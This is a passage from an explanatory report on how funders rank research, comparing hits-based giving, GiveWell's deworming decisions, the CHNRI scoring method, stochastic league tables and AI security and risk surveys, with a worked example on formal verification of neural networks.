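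The history is weaker evidence than it looks, because people rarely write books about failed grants. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this possible bias but pointed out that it hadn't picked its examples from a huge number of philanthropists.

The 2016 argument conflicts with the promise score mainly in how it treats expert opinion. Open Philanthropy also used importance and tractability as criteria, but it expected its best ideas to meet scepticism at first. It was willing to back one side where experts were divided, though it would worry if no expert agreed with it. The promise score averages everyone's ratings, which penalises disputed areas.

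A proposal in Research Professional News would reward disagreement among reviewers by valuing research projects with a formula for pricing share options. The holder of a call option gains if the share price rises and loses only the cost of the option if it falls, so an option on a volatile share is worth more. The formula would similarly help important projects whose review scores have a slightly lower average but a wide spread. But this treats disagreement among reviewers as a measure of how much a project's outcome could vary. Ten reviewers might all agree that a project has a one in ten chance of a huge success, and their scores would then be close together even though the outcome is highly uncertain.

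The funder's current statement of its approach, Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, is more cautious. It keeps the comparison between 500 and 5,000 deaths but adds that the organisation's models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and that failed bets can have real downsides. Coefficient Giving sees this as a practical reason to prefer safer grants in some cases. The worry about optimism resembles the optimizer's curse and is stronger for long shots, because their estimated value depends on a small probability that nobody can measure.

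Coefficient Giving's record includes early support for David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, which later helped him win a Nobel Prize. It also lists two disappointments: its research on spreading genes through mosquito populations to fight malaria hasn't yet saved any lives, and most of the pandemic funding that its grantees lobbied for after COVID-19 never came through. A few cases on each side don't show whether the successes outweigh the failures.

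A large funder's results depend less on luck because it can back more projects. Ten independent projects with a 10 percent chance of success each will all fail about 35 percent of the time, while fifty will all fail about once in 200 tries. A donor who can afford only one such project will probably see it fail. But many donors who each back a different long shot collectively get the same result as one large funder, so a donor who cares about the total good done has no reason to be more cautious than the large funder.

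### Deadlines and false successes

A breakthrough in AI safety may also come too late to be useful. If area B has a 50 percent chance of delivering in time, its average falls to 7.5 units, below A's 10. But if the funder can stop after $1 million, starting with B still averages 0.1 × 0.5 × 150 + 0.9 × 9 = 15.6. Starting with A is better only if B's chance of delivering in time is below about 13 percent.

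That calculation assumes the trial is quick. During a slow trial, the money meant for A goes unspent while A's deadline gets closer, and the harm from the delay can outweigh the value of the answer, as with the three-year study in Malawi.

Many AI safety questions may have no quick test. A battery researcher can measure whether a new design holds more charge, but nobody can fully test a theory about controlling AI systems far more capable than today's until such systems exist. Even practical work can be hard to judge. GiveWell has directed about $10 million since 2013 to technical support for deworming in India, but it acknowledges in its *Lookback* (2026) that it can't reliably measure the effect because it didn't pay for baseline surveys of how many children were getting treatment.

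False successes are more dangerous. In the version of the example where the $1 million trial is right 80 percent of the time, there is an 18 percent chance that B doesn't work but looks as if it does. So far that mistake has cost only the $9 million then spent on B. But suppose a company trusts the faulty method, releases a system it would otherwise have held back, and causes 50 units of harm. The average for starting with B then drops from 18.7 to 9.7, slightly worse than A.

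Safety measures have to be dependable, but funders can still support unpredictable research if someone tests the results strictly before anyone relies on them. Similarly, a new drug has to be safe for almost everyone who takes it, yet most candidate drugs fail in trials. Funding riskier research makes good testing more valuable, which is a reason to fund some of the survey's top-ranked areas as well.

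### Deworming leaves GiveWell's top charities

GiveWell shows how a funder can treat certainty and expected value separately. After correcting the published estimate for deworming in 2011, it went on to recommend deworming charities. At least one was on its list of top charities from 2013 until August 2022, when GiveWell removed all four deworming charities then listed.

GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* introduced a requirement that top charities have "a high likelihood of significant impact", as opposed to a lower likelihood of an enormous one. Deworming did not meet this requirement, though GiveWell still rated it highly cost-effective because treatment is very cheap and there is a small chance that it greatly raises children's incomes later in life. GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households, left the list at the same time because GiveWell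 wanted programmes at least ten times as cost-effective as cash.

GiveWell created the All Grants Fund for donors who care mainly about expected value, and the fund could keep supporting deworming. GiveWell estimated that one of the fund's grants, for syphilis screening in pregnancy, would do about 35 times as much good as cash transfers, more than some of GiveWell's top charities.

In *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* (Green 2022), the economist Dan Stein called GiveWell's decision to drop the programs an overdue clarification. Much of the evidence for deworming came from one study in one region of Kenya, and Stein saw some tension in naming the world's highest-impact charities when the ranking depended on having a certain kind of data. Another economist, Eva Vivalt, expected donations to move to the charities still on the list. Some readers misunderstood the decision. One congratulated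 GiveWell on changing its mind about the evidence, and a staff member replied that it hadn't.

GiveWell has since started to wind down its support for deworming, largely for other reasons. GiveWell (2025) reports that the share of people in Kenya with intestinal worms fell from about 32 percent in 2012 to 6 percent in 2021–22. GiveWell had assumed in its model that without further treatment infections would be as common as before the programme began, so it probably overstated the benefit of continuing. The grants also took up a lot of staff time for the money involved. GiveWell kept funding deworming in four Nigerian states where worms are still common. This is roughly how staged funding works in practice, and it depended on surveys that could show when to stop.

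The 2022 criteria also keep grants made mainly for information off the top charities list. GiveWell's *Investing in Information for Greater Future Impact* counts 18 such grants in 2025, worth about $39 million. One paid for a survey of how much iron-fortified flour people were eating in six Indian cities, and GiveWell used the results in deciding to renew its support for the programme.

### Formal verification in hindsight

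It is still early, in late 2026, to judge the AI survey's ratings, because the two years in its tractability statement are only just ending. But formal verification of AI systems has changed enough to reconsider its ratings now. One aim of this research is to prove that an attacker's altered inputs can't fool a model. Eleven experts gave it an average of 3.82 for importance and 3.09 for tractability, which ranked it 54th.

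In early 2025, writing a proof that a computer could check was mostly slow work for specialists. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures and written the proofs in languages such as Lean, whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. People can therefore rely on these proofs without trusting the AI, as long as they make sure that the formal statement means what they intended.

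Verifying an AI system takes an exact description of the system, an exact statement of what it must do, and a proof that it does so. AI has made the proof much cheaper to write, at least when a reasonably short one exists. A very small network shows what such a proof involves:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

The output never exceeds 1. Each of the two terms is a unit that is either off (zero) or on. If x is below 0, both are off and the output is 0. If x is between 0 and 1, only the first is on and the output is x. If x is above 1, both are on and the output is x − (x − 1) = 1. These cases cover every possible x, so they prove the bound, which no amount of testing could do.

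Two units have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Large language models have millions of units. Researchers can avoid checking every combination by calculating limits for each unit separately, but this loses precision. If x is between 0 and 2, the first term is at most 2 and the second is at least 0, so the output is at most 2. This limit is correct but too loose to prove the claim, and the looseness can build up over many layers of a network.

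A better theorem prover helps only if there is a manageable proof to find. Mathematicians tend to work on statements they have some reason to think are true and provable. Training gives a network billions of parameters that nobody chose with a proof in mind, and the network may not have the property people want. In that case, a verifier can at most find an input that violates the property.

Stating exactly what to prove is often a bigger obstacle. "The output never exceeds 1" and "changing each pixel by less than 1 percent never changes the label" are exact statements, but nobody knows how to write "never helps anyone to build a weapon" as a formula about a language model's output. A proof about such small pixel changes also doesn't cover a sticker on a road sign.

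Making proofs easier to produce may help more with the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that controls access to its weights, because people can often state exactly what such a program should do. AI-written proofs may therefore have done more for access control, one of the areas rated important but hard, than for verifying the networks themselves. They could also help work on verifiable architectures.

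If experts now rated the tractability of formal verification one point higher, its score would be about 15.6 and it would rank 24th, but no one appears to have asked them to rate it again. The new proofs don't show that the original rating of 3.09 was wrong, because the experts were judging what an extra $10 million would achieve, and the progress came from AI companies with far bigger budgets. It would also be unfair to judge the survey by one area chosen because of a surprise in related work. A proper test would compare the survey's results for all 76 ranked sub-areas with what researchers later achieved in them.

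The example suggests a use for small early grants that funders would miss if they asked only about tractability. A funder in 2025 could have paid a few people to write exact safety requirements for the software around AI models. The work might have gone unused at first because proofs were so expensive. But those requirements would still have been needed once AI could write the proofs.

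## Ranking methods that report disagreement separately

A promise score of 9 could mean that every expert gives an area a 3 on both questions, or that half of them rate it very high and half very low. A funder might ignore the first area but pay for a small trial in the second to find out which half is right. Researchers in global health and AI have tried several ways of showing this disagreement in a ranking, and each has a weakness.

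### Scoring research in child health

The Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) method is the AI survey's closest counterpart in health because it ranks research, whereas health league tables rank treatments. Igor Rudan, a global health researcher, led its development from 2005 with World Bank funding. In *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, Rudan (2025) counts more than 200 published exercises that used the method or a modified version.

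In *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method*, Rudan (2016) says the organisers should first settle whose health they want to improve, which diseases and places to cover, how soon they need results, and how much risk the funder will accept. One funder may prefer a single expensive, high-risk project, such as a new vaccine, while another may want a mix of projects. O'Brien and colleagues gave their respondents a sum of money and a deadline, but did not tell them how much risk to accept.

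Experts then propose research questions, the organisers merge duplicates, and the experts judge each question against a few criteria. The five standard ones are:

- answerability: whether a study could answer the question
- effectiveness: whether the answer could lead to an intervention that works
- deliverability: whether health services could provide and afford that intervention
- burden: how much disease it could prevent at most
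- equity: whether disadvantaged people would benefit.

A "yes" counts as 1, a "no" as 0 and an "unsure" as 0.5, and experts can leave a question blank if they don't know enough to judge. The research priority score, from 0 to 100, is the average of the criterion scores. A single low score reduces an average less than it reduces a product. A question that no study could answer would still score 80 if it were perfect on the other four criteria, so readers need to see the criterion scores as well.

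### What the agreement figure adds

The method also gives each question an agreement figure, the share of experts who chose the most common answer. If ten experts are all unsure, the score is 50 and agreement is 100 percent. If five say yes and five say no, the score is still 50, but agreement is 50 percent.

*A WHO global research priority agenda for wasting and nutritional oedema* (Daniel, Bendabenda and colleagues, 2026) used the method to rank research on severe malnutrition in young children. Fifty people from 23 countries scored 150 questions on the four standard criteria other than burden, and the typical question had 33 scorers. The top question, how well smaller rations of therapeutic food work for severely wasted children, scored 93.9 with 89.3 percent agreement. Across all 150 questions, each extra point of score went with about 1.28 extra points of agreement.

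Daniel and colleagues take the high agreement on their top questions as a sign that the experts agreed, and it is. But the score already implied it. Suppose a share p of the experts say yes. Everyone else adds between nothing and half a point, so the score S (as a fraction) lies between p and p + (1 − p) ÷ 2. Rearranging gives:

2S − 1 ≤ p ≤ S

At a score of 93.9, agreement must therefore be between 87.8 and 93.9 percent. The agreement figure is more informative further down the list, because at 67.6, the lowest score in the exercise, agreement could have been as low as 45 percent.

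The agreement figure can also put two groups in the wrong order. If nine experts say yes and one says no, the score is 90 and agreement is 90 percent. If eight say yes and two are unsure, the score is also 90, but agreement is only 80 percent, although nobody in that group disagrees. Rudan describes a newer formula, based on entropy, that uses every answer instead of only the most common one. It has the same problem, giving 72 percent for the first group and 61 percent for the second. The variance of the answers orders the groups correctly, at 0.09 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

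### How far to trust a CHNRI ranking

Rudan reports that rankings stop changing much once 45 to 55 knowledgeable people have scored the questions. Each average in the AI survey came from three to 16 raters. Recent CHNRI exercises also publish confidence intervals, which analysts calculate by repeatedly resampling the experts at random and recomputing the scores. In some exercises, analysts also look for clusters of experts who answered alike, which could reveal opposing groups that an average hides.

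A stable ranking can still depend on who did the scoring. Daniel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which researchers and non-researchers shared only 10 of their top 20 ideas, and experts from rich countries shared eight with experts from poorer ones. In their own exercise, 78 percent of the scorers were researchers, and no patients or parents took part.

The deadline also affects the ranking. The answerability criterion was whether a study could be finished by 2030, which puts basic science at a disadvantage. None of their top 20 questions was about inventing a new intervention, and 13 were about delivering existing ones better. In Rudan's review of earlier exercises, discovery research ranked higher when the horizon was 20 to 30 years.

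The method's users admit other weaknesses. *Setting Research Priorities to Reduce Global Mortality from Childhood Pneumonia by 2015*, an exercise that Rudan led, calls the method's validity "surely imperfect" because the list may leave out good ideas, include fashionable ones, and reflect the opinions of a small group.

There is little evidence that the rankings improve research. A World Health Organization team assessed the uptake by 2022 of 20 newborn health priorities that an exercise had chosen in 2014. Uptake was high for eight, moderate for 11 and low for one. That is encouraging, but researchers might have done much of this work anyway, and Rudan accepts that a real test would compare the results with what would have happened without the ranking.

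### Stochastic league tables

CHNRI's agreement figure measures how much the experts agree. *Stochastic league tables* (Hutubessy, Baltussen and colleagues, 2001) proposes a table that shows how uncertainty affects budget choices. It gives the probability that each programme belongs in the best mix of programmes, for several sizes of budget.

An analyst draws a cost and an effect at random from the plausible ranges for each programme, then ranks the programmes by the ratio of effect to cost. The analyst funds programmes from the top of the list until the money runs out, records which ones were funded, and repeats the process thousands of times. A programme funded in 800 of 1,000 runs scores 80 percent.

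A small invented example needs no computer. Three programmes cost $1 million each, and their results are independent.

| Programme | DALYs averted | Average | In the best mix with $1 million | In the best mix with $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 for certain | 10,000 | 30% | 80% |
| B | 18,000 (40% chance) or 3,000 | 9,000 | 40% | 40% |
| C | 12,000 (50% chance) or 4,000 | 8,000 | 30% | 80% |

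With $1 million, B is the best choice whenever it does well, which is 40 percent of the time. Otherwise, C is best if it does well, and A is best if neither B nor C does. An ordinary ranked list would put A first without showing that it is the best choice less than a third of the time.

The percentages are easy to misuse, though, because they show how often a programme is in the best mix but not how much health its inclusion adds. A funder with $1 million who picks the programme with the highest percentage will choose B and avert 9,000 DALYs on average, although A would avert 10,000. With $2 million, the same rule selects A and C, which together average 18,000, although A and B average 19,000. Someone who wants the most health on average should choose by the averages and use the percentages to see where the choice is uncertain and more research might be worth its cost.

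The method also needs honest ranges. Thousands of runs would not have caught the mistakes in the deworming estimate.

### A version for AI research areas

To build such a table for AI safety research, a survey would have to collect numerical estimates instead of agreement ratings. Each expert could give low, middle and high estimates of how much solving an area's problems would cut the chance of a disaster and what share of those problems $10 million would solve.

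In each run, the analyst would pick one expert per area at random and draw both numbers from that expert's ranges. This would keep an optimist's two answers together, whereas the promise score averages each number separately. The analyst would multiply the two numbers, fund the 15 areas with the highest results with $150 million, and count how often each area made the list. Areas that depend on the same breakthrough would have to succeed or fail together within a run, so someone would also have to estimate those links. Experts may find all of these numbers very hard to give, and a table built on wild guesses could look more scientific than it is.

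The published data allow only a much weaker version. Using the approximate ranges for the promise scores and holding every other score fixed, the chance that a sub-area belongs in the top 15 is about 97 percent for detecting hidden capabilities, 82 percent for multi-agent security, 18 percent for datacenter security and 6 percent for verifiable architectures. These figures, like the ranges, account only for chance variation in which experts replied.

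### Two lists for AI security

Gekker and colleagues, whose 2026 security agenda comes from the research organisation RAND and the security company Irregular, ranked projects twice. One list gives the ten most important areas and the other the ten most cost-effective, according to this formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing projects + 1))

Effort includes coordination and complexity as well as money. Adding 1 counts the new project itself, so if four teams are already at work, a new team gets one fifth of the credit.

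The table shows five of the areas. Importance is on the converted scale, where the top rating counts as 100. The spread is the standard deviation of the original 1-to-5 ratings.

| Area | Importance | Spread | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 1.12 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
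| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| Auditing the security of AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.10 | 1.74 |
| Online hub of security guidance | 8.75 | 1.06 | 2.29 |

The top two areas are almost tied for importance, but experts disagreed much more about the deterrence strategy than about sharing intelligence. A funder who distrusts disputed ratings has a reason to prefer sharing intelligence, while one looking for neglected bets might prefer the deterrence strategy.

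Keeping two lists also shows a conflict that a single score would obscure. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that many of the most important priorities "also rank among the hardest to execute". Security auditing was the only area to score in the top ten for both importance and cost-effectiveness. A hub of guidance documents ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it is easy to set up, although its importance score was less than a fifth of the deterrence strategy's.

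But the second list is also a composite, and effort and existing projects largely determine it. Among the 20 areas with published scores, importance varies by a factor of about five, while the number it is divided by varies by a factor of more than 400. The agenda reports how much experts disagreed about importance but not about effort, so readers can't see the disagreement that could change the cost-effectiveness list most. The count of existing projects is also incomplete because companies and governments keep much of their security work secret.

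The agenda's main tables leave out disagreement. One appendix shows it as a shade between white and red, and another gives the exact figures. Gekker and colleagues chose colours because a spread on the original scale would be confusing next to an average on the converted scale.

Splitting the ranking also caused an oversight. Security auditing had the second-highest cost-effectiveness score of all, but the published list of the ten most cost-effective areas leaves it out, apparently because it was already on the importance list. A note in an appendix mentions the omission. Someone who reads only the cost-effectiveness list will miss the one area that did well on both measures. (Irregular sells security assessments and audits, a conflict of interest that the agenda discloses. Leaving auditing off a list hardly looks like self-promotion.)

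### Distributions of severity

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of 272 experts who rated 24 risks, such as fraud, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. The survey ranks risks rather than research, but it deals with uncertainty more directly than the promise score does. For each risk, the experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophic outcome could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

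They did this for two scenarios. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks were still above 10 percent, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

MIT's interactive page *Severity Rankings* lets readers sort the risks by the chance of catastrophe or by average severity, or see the full distributions. Average severity alone can hide the chance of catastrophe, because a risk that is certain to be moderate (3 out of 5) has the same average as one that is equally likely to be negligible or catastrophic. Readers can also see how much the countermeasures lower each risk. That reduction is closer to what a funder wants than a tractability rating, though it doesn't include the cost of the countermeasures.

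Even a full distribution can hide disagreement if it is averaged over experts. An average 10 percent chance of catastrophe could come from 272 people who all say 10 percent, or from 27 who are certain of it and 245 who see no chance. The experts share the same uncertainty in the first case and disagree in the second, and a funder would need the individual answers to tell which case applies.

### Several scores and no total

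In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch gave ten existing research areas separate scores out of 10 for how much they would help prevent AI from threatening humanity's existence, how much a researcher would learn from them, and how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and would be in 2030. Critch did not add up the scores and called them "entirely subjective".

| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
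|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations (theory of decisions and agency) | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice (combining many people's preferences) | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

A student choosing what to study might start with agent foundations, which has the highest educational value of the ten. A funder might care about helpfulness and neglectedness instead. Multiplying those two columns for 2020 puts accountability first and interpretability second. With the 2030 forecast, accountability stays first but interpretability falls to joint fifth, because Critch expected many more people to be working on it by then. A single total would have to favour one of these readers and one date.

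The table contains one person's opinions, so it doesn't show how much people disagree. Its scores also have the same problem with units as the survey's ratings, and multiplying its columns is no more rigorous than multiplying importance by tractability.

### The funder still has to choose

Reporting scores separately leaves funders to combine them, which they may do badly. In 2009 the World Health Organization showed representatives of funding agencies the top research priorities for five causes of child death. Sixteen of the representatives ranked the priorities and divided an imaginary $100 among them. Rudan reports that their preferences often differed from those of researchers, and also between types of funder. A funder that sees separate scores can choose weights that favour a project it already likes, and outsiders may never know. The promise score at least has fixed, public weights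 that apply to every area, though nobody has shown that they are the right ones.

Some comparisons need no weights. Computational social choice equals or beats human–robot interaction in every column of Critch's table for 2020, so nobody who wants more of all three qualities has a reason to rank human–robot interaction above it. The same test rules out five more of the ten areas, leaving agent foundations, interpretability, computational social choice and accountability. The funder has to weigh one quality against another only when choosing among those four. The test works less well with more columns, because an area can then stay on the list by scoring best on one minor quality. It also treats a one-point difference as real, though subjective scores may not be that precise.

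In a national CHNRI exercise in India, nearly 900 experts scored the research ideas, and a separate, larger reference group decided how much each criterion should count. Experts on malnutrition may know which study is feasible, but that doesn't qualify them to decide how much fairness matters compared with innovation. An AI safety funder could similarly publish its weights before it sees the scores, then check whether slightly different weights would have changed which research it funded.
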